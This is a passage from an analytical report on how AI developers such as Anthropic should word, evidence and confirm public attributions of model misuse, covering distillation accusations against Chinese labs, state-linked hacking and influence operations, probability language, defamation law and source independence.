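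The interest probably distorts some claims more than others. Most of the names are likely right, because naming the wrong lab would be embarrassing and could lead to a lawsuit, and five of Anthropic's seven names match the agencies'. Anthropic has more freedom in choosing what to count and over what period, and in deciding how much the distillation mattered. It wrote in February that the labs' apparently rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Counting exchanges can't establish that without an estimate of how good the Chinese models would have been otherwise. Anthropic's only published support is a brief mention of its own research, which found that even fewer exchanges can improve a model considerably. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither Anthropic nor the agencies had measured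 how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector.

Anthropic's accusations could both help and hurt it commercially. If Chinese models are good because they copied Claude, Anthropic's lead looks more impressive. But the accusations also signal to investors that a competitor can copy Anthropic's most valuable product cheaply, so a company that cared only about its share price might have kept quiet. Osmonbekov's article connected the Alibaba dispute with doubts, ahead of a stock market listing, about whether such a lead is defensible.

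Other American developers have made similar accusations, but these only partly corroborate Anthropic's. OpenAI warned lawmakers about DeepSeek earlier in February, and its logs are independent of Anthropic's, but it competes with the same Chinese labs. As politicians and officials repeat such claims, it also becomes harder to tell how many independent sources there are. In written testimony to a House committee in April, the policy analyst Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create its R1 model, citing OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in his footnotes. TechRadar reports that a State Department cable asked diplomats to raise the issue abroad and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same three labs as in Anthropic's February post. The testimony and the cable might both rely on Anthropic, in which case they and the post are not three independent sources.

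Officials can also claim more than the developer has published. CyberScoop reports that in June Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, which was then among Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus, an older line of models. The only lab it describes as trying to distil Fable is Zhipu, which gave up. Kratsios may have had information that Anthropic left out, but Anthropic's report doesn't support his accusation.

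Many people also find the complaint hypocritical. CyberScoop notes that the American labs face lawsuits from artists, authors and media companies over their training data, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle one. This is relevant to how much sympathy Anthropic deserves and perhaps to what the law should be, but not to whether Alibaba's staff ran the accounts.

Anthropic says it went public because the problem is too big for one company. It argues that labs that copy a model are unlikely to copy its safeguards, so dangerous abilities could reach armies and intelligence services, and that other developers, cloud companies and governments have to act together to prevent this. It also says it consistently supported export controls before making the accusations. That makes it less likely that it invented a case to fit a new policy, although evidence of this kind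 would have been useful to it all along. Victims nearly always have a stake in the outcome, but that isn't enough reason to dismiss what they report, and in distillation cases the developer often has the only records.

A developer has to show its evidence to someone else before its accusation can be treated as proven. Anthropic wrote at the end of its February post that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it only described the evidence. The accused labs, which have as large a stake as anyone, could not tell from the post which accounts, dates or researchers Anthropic meant.

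## How should a developer word an attribution?

Better wording would have shown readers how sure Anthropic was that a Chinese state group ran GTG-1002, though it would not have settled whether one did. A developer can express the probability of a claim in five main ways.

| Format | Example | Do readers recover the probability? | Can anyone score it later? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | "Country X's government did this" | No, it sounds certain | Only as a claim of 100% | None |
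| Undefined word | "likely" | Often not | No | None |
| Word with a key elsewhere | "likely", with a link to a table | Slightly more often | Yes, if writers keep to the key | One page, written once |
| Word with a range in the sentence | "likely (55–80%)" | Usually | Yes | Analysts must agree on a range |
| Number alone | "55–80%" or "about 70%" | Usually | Yes | The same, and staff may resist |

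In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, a range in the sentence helped readers much more than a linked key did.

Undefined words for probability can mislead readers. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. Among themselves, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but they told President John F. Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were favourable.

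Some security organisations publish a glossary of the terms their analysts use, as the Center for Internet Security does in *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*. But a glossary helps readers only if the writers use the terms it defines. Friedman and colleagues point out that American agencies printed fourteen defined probability terms in their 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election, then used none of them in their key judgements. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the NSA had "moderate confidence". Even with the glossary, readers could not tell how probable any of the three agencies considered the claim.

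The best default is to print a word with a range, such as "likely (55–80%)", because this gives journalists a word to copy. If the developer prints only "55–80%", journalists will pick their own word, and some will pick "highly likely". There is still a reasonable case for omitting the word, since people understood a range alone as well as a range with a word. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) also found that verbal probabilities conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers did the opposite. A developer that calls state involvement "unlikely" may therefore unintentionally seem to advise a government to do nothing.

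A developer should not expect to gain credibility by stating its confidence as a number instead of in words. Collins and Mandel found that using numbers made forecasters more credible when they had given a low probability to an event that then happened, less credible when they had given a low probability to an event that didn't happen, and no more or less credible when they had given a high probability. Most published attributions are claims the developer thinks are probably true, which makes them similar to high-probability forecasts, so the choice between numbers and words may have little effect on its reputation.

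### Do numbers suggest false precision?

The usual objection to numbers is that they look too precise. Friedman and colleagues tested how much accuracy people lose by being less precise by rounding 888,328 forecasts about world politics to the midpoints of broader categories. The forecasts were percentages that 1,832 volunteers had given between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency.

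Their measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 (0.4²) if the event happens and 0.36 (0.6²) if it doesn't.

| Categories | Similar wording | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase, top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | "We assess", "we believe" | 31.4% | 562% |
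| Three | Low, moderate or high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Seven, equally wide | An older American scale | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Seven, current American ranges | "Likely (55–80%)" | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The increases for the best forecasters are so large partly because their original errors were tiny. Someone who gives 95% to an event that happens scores 0.0025. Rounding that forecast to 83.3%, the midpoint of the highest of three categories, raises the score 11-fold to 0.028, although both forecasts are on the correct side of 50%.

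Friedman and colleagues conclude that analysts should add numerical estimates to their words. Their more useful finding for threat reports is that rounding to the seven official ranges barely reduced ordinary forecasters' accuracy. A developer can therefore write "55–80%" without having to choose between 70% and 73%. Accuracy fell much more with categories as coarse as "we assess" and "high confidence", which many threat reports use. A team might justify narrower ranges once it has an exceptional record.

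The study covers only forecasts, made on average 76 days before the question closed. The researchers expect that people can judge past and present facts at least as precisely, but they had no data on this, and a hacker who plants false evidence could make such judgments harder. None of the volunteers used the words. The researchers only simulated the effect of broader categories, so the losses do not include any caused by misreading the terms.

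Analysts don't need strong maths skills to express confidence in numbers. Once the researchers allowed for forecasting skill, numeracy and education did not predict how finely the volunteers could distinguish probabilities. An hour's training and working in a group both helped. Wintle and colleagues also describe an eight-year trial in a Canadian intelligence unit, where a manager named Barnes had analysts add a score out of ten, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first because they worried that readers would think the numbers were scientific calculations. According to Barnes, they got used to it, and people paid more attention to the judgements because of the numbers. Barnes was promoting the scheme, so his account may be favourable, but a developer could adopt his format if its analysts are reluctant to use percentages.

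Ranges have a drawback when one claim depends on another and readers need to combine the probabilities. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* reports experiments in which people, including intelligence analysts, calculated more accurately with single numbers than with words, but ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" gave them no advantage over words. If each of two linked claims is likely (55–80%), the chance that both are true is between 30% and 64%, so the combined claim might not be likely. Few readers will work that out, so the developer should calculate and publish the combined probability.

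### A model statement

Existing guidance covers parts of the problem. OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025), a common format for exchanging threat data, distinguishes who carried out a campaign ("attributed-to") from where it came from ("originates-from"), and has an optional field for confidence. A 2017 OASIS proposal for that field converted both probability words and low, medium or high ratings into a single number from 0 to 100. This suits software, but it merges likelihood with analytic confidence. MISP's *Expressing confidence*, guidance for users of a threat-sharing platform, encourages analysts to add contrary evidence.

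AI developers have no comparable guidance from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) covers the exchange of information about threat actors but contains no rules for wording an attribution. It warns that companies will report incidents inconsistently if the definition of an incident is vague. Companies will also use "likely" inconsistently if its meaning is vague, and the forum would be an obvious place for developers to agree on a scale.

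A good statement makes a separate judgement on each of the five claims inside an attribution, from "these accounts belong together" to "a government directed the work". Take an invented example:

> **Before:** A state-sponsored group from Country X used our model to break into three telecoms companies.

Suppose the developer found 14 accounts that shared a payment card, a server and some unpublished code. The users typed during Country X's office hours, and their files carried its time zone. One account contained a draft invoice from a security contractor, and one user named a ministry as the customer. The developer could then publish this:

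> **After:** Our judgements as of 1 December 2026 are below. The percentages are our analysts' estimates, not the output of a formula.

| Claim | Likelihood | Confidence, and why | Leading alternative | What would change the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group ran all 14 accounts | Almost certain (95–99%) | High: card, server and code all match | A reseller with several customers | Signs of unrelated users on the server |
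| The group was in Country X | Very likely (80–95%) | Moderate: hours and time zone agree, but users can fake both | Imitators elsewhere | Payment or login records from another country |
| Who the people were | No judgement | Only user names found | None assessed | A match with a known person |
| They worked for a private contractor | Likely (55–80%) | Low: one draft invoice, unverified | Government staff | The contractor's records |
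| Country X's government ordered or paid for the work | Likely (55–80%) | Low: one user's unverified statement | Thieves planning to sell the data | A payment record, or the stolen data appearing for sale |

The original sentence wrongly implied that the developer was equally sure about the country and the government. Its evidence about the government was much weaker. The new version replaces "state-sponsored" with "ordered or paid for", so that a reader who disagrees knows what to dispute. The likelihood of government involvement covers both a contractor working for the ministry and the ministry's own staff, so readers don't have to combine the last two rows.

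The other columns help people who have to act. If there is a 20–45% chance that the government was not involved, an official considering sanctions needs to know what else might have happened. Other companies can see from the last column which records to check. The date lets readers tell whether a later report reflects a new judgement. They could not tell this when Anthropic went from "high confidence" to "suspected" in the GTG-1002 case.

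The developer also has to define its confidence ratings. It might reserve "high" for cases where it has several independent kinds of evidence and its analysts have tested alternative explanations. It might use "moderate" when the evidence is direct but has one serious gap, and "low" when the judgement depends on a single unverified source or on general knowledge. It should state likelihood and confidence in separate columns or sentences, as Directive 203 requires of American analysts.

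A report with 30 cases can't have 30 such tables, so in a minor case the developer can cover only the claims it actually makes. Software can help with the technical claims. For *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (2026), Kekatos, Curcă and colleagues built a system that labels each piece of malware data by a fixed rule, for example "corroborated" if at least one source besides the original has reported it. A developer could label its server and account data similarly, but its analysts would still have to judge who employed the operator.

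A more serious objection is that the new version is weaker. Country X's government could quote "55–80%" in its denial, and a hedged accusation might deter hackers less. This objection is probably partly right, and it may be one reason governments rarely state a level of confidence when they accuse each other. But the original sentence was more forceful only because it claimed a certainty the developer didn't have. If a developer made ten such accusations with 70% confidence in each, and its estimates were sound, about three would be false.

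Stating how likely an attribution is can also let a developer expose more of the governments that misused its models. It can publish some of the cases where it is 70% confident, which it would have to leave out if it named governments only when nearly certain. Readers will also give more weight to "almost certain (95–99%)" if they have seen the same developer use lower ranges elsewhere.

### Headline, summary and body

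A developer should give a claim the same likelihood wherever the claim appears. Anthropic broke this rule in the Emirates case and in its two accounts of GTG-1002.

A headline can leave out the range but should keep the word. If there isn't room for that, the developer should use a claim it is surer of. For the invented case, "Country X hacks telecoms companies with AI" is wrong because it states a 55–80% claim as fact. "Hackers used AI to break into three telecoms companies" is accurate and short, and the summary can then give the rest:

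> A group very likely (80–95%) based in Country X used our model to break into three telecoms companies. The country's government likely (55–80%) ordered or paid for the work, but our only direct evidence is one user's statement. The group may instead have planned to sell the data.

The same rule should apply to social media posts, interviews and testimony, where executives speak from memory. Someone who did not work on the case can compare each version with the table before publication. Software could do part of that check. In the system by Kekatos and colleagues, a language model must cite a piece of evidence for each statement in a summary. The software marks statements without a citation as unsupported and drops those that cite nonexistent evidence, which was about 12% in a large test. A developer could number its judgements and have software flag any sentence that mentions a government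 without citing a judgement. A person would still have to check that the sentence is no stronger than the judgement it cites.

Journalists may drop the qualifiers, as some did with GTG-1002, and no format can prevent this. But a printed probability range would give the developer firmer grounds to ask for a correction, since "certain" contradicts "55–80%". Developers can also make qualifiers harder to drop by putting them inside the claim, as in "a group very likely based in Country X", instead of in a separate sentence at the end of the section.

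### What defamation law protects

American and English law both give a developer reasons to state its opinion clearly and explain what it is based on. Its lawyers may still prefer phrases such as "linked to", because they think a vague accusation is harder to sue over. Lawsuits are mostly a risk when the developer names people or companies, since a foreign ministry is unlikely to sue.

Putting "we assess" in front of an accusation is not enough to protect a developer from a defamation claim in the United States. Miesen's *The Fact-Opinion Dilemma* explains that the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, treats a defamatory opinion as grounds for a lawsuit only if it implies undisclosed defamatory facts. *After Milkovich (1998)* describes courts that used this test and protected opinions when the underlying facts were present. In 1990, the Supreme Court decided a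 case about a newspaper column that implied Michael Milkovich, a school wrestling coach, had lied under oath. The court ruled that opinions can be defamatory and have no broad constitutional protection, according to MTSU's *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co*. Communications Lawyer's *Demystifying the Law on Opinion* (2016) adds that an opinion can still lead to liability if it implies knowledge of undisclosed defamatory facts.

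England has a defence of honest opinion under the *Defamation Act 2013*. The statement must be an opinion and must indicate its basis "in general or specific terms", and an honest person must have been able to hold the opinion on the facts. Preston (2024), in *When can a libel be defended as honest opinion*, warns that even lawyers sometimes find it hard to tell whether the defence applies.

The statement "Company Y is linked to state hackers" (an invented example) gives no basis for the accusation and suggests that the developer knows something it isn't telling. "We judge it likely (55–80%) that Company Y ran these accounts, because the users uploaded its unpublished invoices and logged in from its office network" gives both the opinion and the reasons. The second version is probably easier to defend as opinion, although it is more specific.

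An attribution that gives its evidence could still be legally risky in some cases. A court could treat "Company Y ran these accounts" as a statement of fact, whatever percentage comes with it. Any evidence the developer cites, such as invoices, must also be real, and a developer that publishes worldwide may face courts with different rules. Lawyers should still review any report that names a person or a company, and check that it gives reasons for each accusation as well as that its wording is cautious.

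An attribution is hardest to word when the developer can't publish its best evidence. Anthropic admitted withholding evidence on GTG-1002, but it was accusing an unnamed group and a government. A developer that admitted withholding evidence after accusing a named company would be telling readers outright that its opinion depended on undisclosed facts.

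## How much evidence should a developer publish?

If a developer withholds its evidence, readers have to take its word, and they have the most reason to hesitate when it accuses a government or a competitor. Critics of Anthropic's GTG-1002 report complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, but these would not have shown who hired the hackers. A developer should therefore choose what evidence to publish based on which of its claims readers have reason to doubt.

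### Four levels of disclosure

| Level | Example | What outsiders can check | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of evidence | "Payment records, working hours and a draft contract" | Whether such evidence could support the claim | Operators learn which mistakes to avoid |
| Indicators of compromise | Domains, IP addresses, file hashes | Whether the same activity appears in their own records | Operators abandon the infrastructure, and some of it belongs to hacking victims |
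| Redacted exchanges | Prompts with the names removed | Whether the words support the developer's reading of them | Readers identify a user or victim, and imitators get a model to copy |
| Full data for vetted reviewers | Complete logs, read under a confidentiality agreement | Whether the developer left out contrary evidence | Loss of privacy, leaks, and reviewers who depend on the developer |

Just listing the kinds of evidence helps readers and does little harm. For the three Iranian propaganda institutions, Anthropic explained that the users had named their employers in conversation, that their documents carried the institutions' branding, and that public sources confirmed some of their roles. Readers can't verify this without seeing the documents, but they can judge that it would be good evidence of who employed the users. Future Iranian operators may respond by removing the branding,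 but anyone trying to hide an employer would probably think of that anyway.

Indicators let others search for the same activity. For the network of about 70 fake news sites, Anthropic published a sample of the domains and a deployment identifier that all the sites shared, and offered the full list separately. Other companies can use these to check that the sites belong together, but not that LKM Company ran them or whether a customer paid for the articles about Congo. Most indicators have the same limit. A contractor uses the same servers whether or not a ministry has hired it, so the servers show that an operation happened but seldom who ordered it.

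Indicators can also point to the wrong party. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes how the hackers who attacked Sony Pictures controlled their malware through other people's computers, including mail servers and university machines in several countries. A developer that publishes the IP address of such a computer should say that it probably belongs to a victim.

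Redacted exchanges are the one kind of evidence that few other investigators can offer. Anthropic quoted the man in Bangladesh who mass-produced false stories as writing that "no one knows the news is fake". That line is better evidence that he meant to deceive people than a list of domains would be. If a claim about a sponsor depends on a sentence in which the user named a customer, the developer could likewise publish that sentence and the text just before and after it. Readers would still have to trust that nothing elsewhere in the log contradicts it.

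Logs are hard to redact because they contain other people's words as well as the user's. According to Anthropic, the operation that promoted an exiled Iranian opposition group analysed about 52,000 archived messages to profile people inside Iran. Publishing even a few of those messages could help the Iranian authorities find the people who wrote them. If a user has posted the model's output online, anyone can also find the account by searching for a quoted sentence, even if the developer has redacted all the names.

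Only someone with the full data can look for what the developer left out, such as signs of a second customer. Reading the finished report before its release, as the former Pentagon official Andrew Weber did with Anthropic's, is not enough. A reviewer would need to read the logs and be free to publish a disagreement, and should preferably be appointed by someone other than the developer. But such a review would show a stranger the private conversations of people who may be innocent, so the developer should allow it rarely and share only the part of the log that bears on the disputed claim.

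By default, a developer should disclose more evidence as its claim becomes more damaging. If it attributes misuse to an unnamed cluster, it can publish only indicators. If it names a company, it should add the evidence that connects the company to the accounts, with redacted excerpts where possible. If it accuses a government or a competitor and can't publish its best evidence, it should have an outsider examine that evidence first.

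### Sony Pictures and APT1

In November 2014 hackers calling themselves the "Guardians of Peace" stole and leaked emails, personal information and unreleased films from Sony Pictures. They threatened cinemas if the studio released *The Interview*, a comedy about the assassination of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un. On 19 December the FBI announced that the North Korean government was responsible. As Davis and colleagues recount, it gave three reasons:

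1. The malware that deleted Sony's data resembled malware that the FBI knew North Korean actors had written.
2. The attack used some of the same infrastructure as earlier activity linked to North Korea.
3. The tools resembled those in a North Korean attack on South Korean banks.

The FBI said it could not share the evidence behind these reasons because it had to protect "sensitive sources and methods". It disclosed only the kinds of evidence it had used. Many experts agreed that North Korea had the means and the motive, but others doubted that it was responsible or asked for more proof. They had difficulty judging the claim because all three reasons compared the Sony attack with earlier attacks. Readers who didn't know why the FBI blamed North Korea for those earlier attacks had nothing to check, and a longer list of files from Sony's network would not have helped them.

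The evidence came out in stages. In February 2016 the security company Novetta and a coalition that included Symantec, Kaspersky and Trend Micro published a technical analysis connecting the attack to the Lazarus group, but they did not blame the North Korean state. In September 2018 the US Department of Justice unsealed a 179-page criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. Investigators had used about 100 warrants to search roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts. They connected accounts the hackers had used to prepare attacks with accounts Park had used in his job at a company the FBI considers a front for the North Korean government. This was evidence about whom the hackers worked for, which the FBI had not offered in 2014. No court has tested it, because Park has never stood trial.

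It is hard to tell how much the complaint itself changed people's minds. By 2018 researchers had also connected Lazarus to the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and to the WannaCry attack of 2017, so the sceptics had other reasons to reconsider. But the case shows that experts can reasonably doubt an attribution that later evidence supports, and that evidence can become publishable with time. A developer that withholds evidence because an investigation is still running could commit to reviewing that decision a year later.

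The security company Mandiant took the opposite approach in February 2013. It reported that a group it called APT1 had stolen hundreds of terabytes of data from at least 141 organisations over seven years. Mandiant traced the group to four large networks in China and concluded that the Chinese government employed it, or at least knew about it. It suggested that the group was Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. According to Davis and colleagues, Mandiant described the buildings where it thought the hackers worked, identified three people, and released more than 3,000 indicators, including domains, encryption certificates and hashes of malware from over 40 families.

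Mandiant admitted that publishing the indicators would shorten their useful life, because the hackers would change their infrastructure, and defenders would then have to start again. It decided that exposing the link to China was more important.

The report still drew criticism. China's defence ministry said it lacked technical proof and that IP addresses can be stolen. Jeffrey Carr, who ran a rival security company, wrote that the report had "critical analytic flaws" and had not satisfactorily ruled out other actors or false flags. The 3,000 indicators could not resolve Carr's objection, which was to the step from a group of hackers in China to a particular army unit. Mandiant's conclusion held up fairly well. In 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers from Unit 61398, one of whom used an alias that Mandiant had published.

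Publishing a lot of evidence did not end the disagreement over APT1, but it made the disagreement more useful. Carr could point to the step in Mandiant's argument that he found weak, whereas critics of the FBI in 2014 could do little except ask for more evidence. A developer that publishes its evidence should expect specific criticism like Carr's and be ready to answer it. Mandiant published thousands of indicators showing that the break-ins belonged together, but much less evidence for its claim about the army, where readers needed it more.

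### Proposals for a standard

*The Law & Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) argues that international law should require governments that publicly accuse other states to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the claim. The test is what outsiders can do with the evidence, so the paper does not prescribe a list of documents. A single payment record might pass, while a hundred pages of malware analysis would fail if nobody could use them to check who was responsible.

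Governments have resisted such standards, and Eichensehr names the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands as blocking them. Canada's official position, as quoted by NATO's cyber defence research centre (CCDCOE), is that states have "no obligation to publicly provide the basis" of an attribution. The governments' best argument is that a strict rule would prevent them from making some true accusations, because the proof may come from a secret source such as an informant or an intercepted call. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* proposes a compromise called "reasonable transparency", in which governments explain their reasoning but may strategically withhold some information.

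A developer has a weaker case for secrecy than an intelligence agency, because its main source is its own logs, and any user who has read a threat report knows it keeps them. It must protect its users' privacy, its detection methods and anyone who sent it a tip, but it can often do so by removing details. Anthropic's evidence that the 70 websites belonged together passes Eichensehr's test, but its evidence that a Chinese state group ran GTG-1002 does not. Its accusations of illicit distillation against Chinese labs also fail the test, because outsiders can't cross-check "request metadata" without knowing what that metadata was.

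A strict standard would have drawbacks for companies too. Eichensehr points out in a second article, *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, that attributions by companies and other private groups are often faster and more detailed than those by governments, and cover cases that governments choose not to discuss. If a developer had to prove every claim before publishing, defenders would wait longer for warnings. The developer can avoid this delay by publishing the cluster at once and naming the sponsor later, or not at all.

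Davis and colleagues propose handing the whole job of attribution to a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations around the world. A victim would ask it to investigate, and it would choose which cases to accept. Small teams would examine the evidence separately before comparing conclusions, and members who disagreed could publish a minority opinion. The consortium would publish its findings with a level of confidence but would not recommend any punishment.

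Governments could give the consortium information but not join it. The researchers would exclude them because they accuse one another for political purposes, often refuse to publish their evidence, and would steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own operations. As a result, the consortium would sometimes have to admit that it couldn't reach a conclusion without secret intelligence. Funding is also unresolved. The study suggests charities or large technology companies as funders. Microsoft, which had proposed its own attribution body, paid for the research. Nobody appears to have set up such a consortium.

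The proposed consortium would not suit AI misuse well, because many of the experts who understand a developer's logs work for its competitors, and the developer would hesitate to show them how its safeguards work. But a single company could adopt parts of the plan. Two of its analysts could examine a case separately before discussing it. The company could also show its findings to the parties concerned and invite a response before publishing. This would give suspects less chance than usual to destroy evidence, because a developer that has closed the accounts already holds the logs. A company such as LKM might have had an innocent explanation for some of what Anthropic found, and if it had refused to answer, publication would have been delayed by only a few days.

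Two frameworks explain how to organise evidence about influence operations. One, published by James Pamment and Victoria Smith in 2022, separates technical evidence (such as shared servers), behavioural evidence (how the accounts act) and contextual evidence (whose interests the content serves). It also distinguishes open sources from a company's private data and from classified material. A developer that sorted its evidence this way would quickly see when a claim about a sponsor rested only on contextual evidence, and readers would see which parts they could check themselves.

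In 2025 the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, introduced an "exposure matrix" that sorts media channels by how closely they are tied to a state. Its categories, from the closest tie to the weakest, are official, state-controlled, state-linked and state-aligned. "State-aligned" is for channels that behave like part of a state's operation without a proven connection. Anthropic's three Iranian operations would need a stronger word than "aligned" on this scale. However, the matrix classifies channels, while a developer usually has to classify people, and a freelancer does not become an agent of the state by writing for a state-controlled broadcaster.

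### When publicity serves a purpose

How much evidence a developer should publish depends on what it hopes to achieve, so more disclosure isn't always better. In *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Egloff and Smeets (2023) treat a government's decision to accuse someone publicly as a trade-off between many considerations, and offer a framework for making that decision. Their argument applies to developers too. A warning to likely targets has to describe the method but can leave out the culprit. Only an accusation has to persuade strangers that the name is right, and even a persuasive accusation may achieve little, because some attackers don't care about exposure, as Davis and colleagues observe.

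Exposure can also teach an operator to hide better. In February 2026 journalists began to publish leaked documents from Politology, Wagner's former influence branch. *Breached* (INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, 2026) describes internal memos from that March and May that set out the network's response. It planned to split up its departments and move to a new office. Staff had to remove names and other sensitive details from anything they typed into an AI model, and delete temporary sessions straight after use. Politology also decided to run models on its own hardware, where no developer could see the prompts.

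If the staff had obeyed the memos, OpenAI and Anthropic would have lost much of their best evidence. Apparently not everyone did, because the network's media coordinator in the Central African Republic was still paying for ChatGPT and Claude in April and May. The memos show that such operators read what others publish about them and change their rules within weeks. Because the memos were a reaction to press reports about a leak and not to a threat report, they can't tell us how much a developer loses by publishing. Still, a developer should be slow to reveal the mistake that gave a user away, especially while it is still looking for the user's colleagues.

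### Who can confirm an attribution?

Outside investigators can sometimes confirm what a developer can't publish. The Central African case, GTG-04001, began with them. INPACT/AEOW's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) explains that the investigators obtained two invoices, each for a subscription of a little over €20 a month. The billing address was a residential building in central Madrid. By tracing the email addresses on the invoices to other online accounts, the investigators identified Politology's media coordinator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. They then took their findings to both developers.

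The invoices also show why a billing name is poor evidence. One invoice from OpenAI was in the name of a man who had recently worked at the French embassy in Bangui. Media outlets tied to Politology had been smearing him. An investigator with only the billing records might have concluded that a French official was using ChatGPT to monitor the Central African press.

Each side could check something that the other couldn't. OpenAI matched the subscriptions to a group of accounts, which made it much less likely that the invoices were forged. It found that the users mostly translated and summarised press coverage of the country. A diplomat or an aid worker might ask for the same, so these requests alone would hardly have revealed an influence operation. Anthropic found stronger evidence, including daily propaganda for the station Radio Lengo Songo and contracts that required its staff to be loyal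 to Russia.

Anthropic writes that the outside investigators "independently confirmed the identities" of the people involved. The investigators were independent of Anthropic, but they were also the source of the tip, so whether they provided a second opinion depends on the claim.

| Claim in GTG-04001 | What the investigators had | What Anthropic published from its own investigation |
|---|---|---|
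| The user produced propaganda for the radio station | Reporting on the station's links to Wagner | Detailed descriptions of the user's work |
| Who the user was | Invoices, email addresses and social media accounts | The user's language, location and role, but no name |
| The user worked for Politology | Leaked documents and people in local media | An assessment, without the evidence behind it |
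| Russian foreign intelligence (the SVR) controlled Politology | Leaked documents and a human source | Nothing beyond the existing assessment |

The two sets of evidence about the propaganda are separate and support each other well. Anthropic's claim of state direction also rests partly on the SVR's control of Politology, but Anthropic published no further evidence of that control.

### When two confirmations share one source

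Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the SVR controls Politology. A news report that is nine times as likely if this is true as if it is false should raise the reader's estimate to 90%. A second report of the same quality, based on separate evidence, should raise it to about 99%. But if the second relies on the same documents as the first, the reader should stay close to 90%, however many newspapers carry the story. To tell the two situations apart, it helps to ask whether the second source would have reached the same conclusion if the first had been wrong.

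Much of the reporting on Politology would fail this test because it relies on a single leak. INPACT/AEOW's *Love Me Alone* (2026) explains that the African newspaper *The Continent* received 1,431 pages of internal documents, which a consortium including Forbidden Stories, the Dossier Center, iStories and openDemocracy then investigated. If the documents were forged, all of these outlets could have been wrong. Having more outlets involved still helps, because more people looked for signs of forgery, but it doesn't make them independent sources. Anthropic's description of the radio station as a Wagner creation also came from All Eyes on Wagner, apparently from INPACT/AEOW's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026). That report drew on the same leak for much of its account of Politology.

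Other evidence does not depend on the first leak. INPACT/AEOW's *Anatomy of deception* (2026) cites a source, consulted by Forbidden Stories, who said that an SVR adviser on Africa was directly involved in the takeover. Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil* gives the account of a Central African journalist who had worked for the network and described its cash payments and intimidation. That account is good evidence of how Politology operated in Bangui, but not of who controlled it from Moscow. In the newer leak, the network's own security staff treated the first leak as a genuine breach.

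Genuine documents can contain false claims. The journalists found that Politology tended to exaggerate its results to its superiors in Moscow, so its budgets are better evidence of what it planned to pay for than of what it achieved.

Accusations from three governments may not independently confirm the journalists' findings. Argentina announced in June 2025 that its intelligence services had identified a network led by two Politology representatives. Angola arrested two men associated with the group that August, and the Dominican Republic detained another in September. According to the memo quoted by INPACT/AEOW, information from the breach had reached third parties and led to the accusations in all three countries. If so, the governments and the journalists may have started from the same stolen files. But the memo's author may have been guessing, and police who arrest someone can search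 phones and question witnesses, so even an investigation that began with the leak may have produced its own evidence.

Confirmations can also be circular. Anthropic cited All Eyes on Wagner in September, and INPACT/AEOW cited Anthropic's investigation in October. Someone who followed the references could easily count two sources for the SVR's role, even though Anthropic had published no new evidence of it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's findings have a similar weakness, because although each company had its own logs, it knew before opening them who was supposed to be behind the accounts.

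Another developer's tip is more useful when it concerns behaviour that both companies can see separately. OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator in Kenya who had returned to its platform after an earlier ban, and Anthropic then found someone mass-producing political tweets. Matching templates and hashtags in the two companies' logs would be good evidence of a single operator, but they would reveal little about who was paying the operator, since neither company would have seen the payment.

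In the GTG-54009 case, Anthropic banned an account that was building a surveillance platform, and attributed the work to the company S2T or someone acting for it. Anthropic says its findings "independently corroborate" a 2023 investigation by Forbidden Stories, which described an S2T product with closely matching abilities from a brochure in files leaked from the Colombian military. Anthropic doesn't explain how it identified S2T. If the account itself contained the company's name, the match is real corroboration, but if Anthropic's investigators recognised the company from the brochure, they have used the same evidence twice.

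A developer can prevent most of this confusion by stating what each outside party saw and when. For GTG-04001, Anthropic might have written: "Outside investigators identified the user from invoices. We know from our logs what the user produced. The claim that the SVR controls Politology comes from the investigators' reporting, and we have no separate evidence for it." If Anthropic did have separate evidence, it could have described it there instead.

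## How can a developer find and correct its attribution errors?

A developer that puts probabilities on its claims can later check how accurate those probabilities were. Its analysts are well calibrated if about 90% of the claims they put at 90% turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. A single case can't show whether they are well calibrated, because about one in ten claims put at 90% should be wrong. The developer needs a record of many claims and how each turned out.

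### Keeping score

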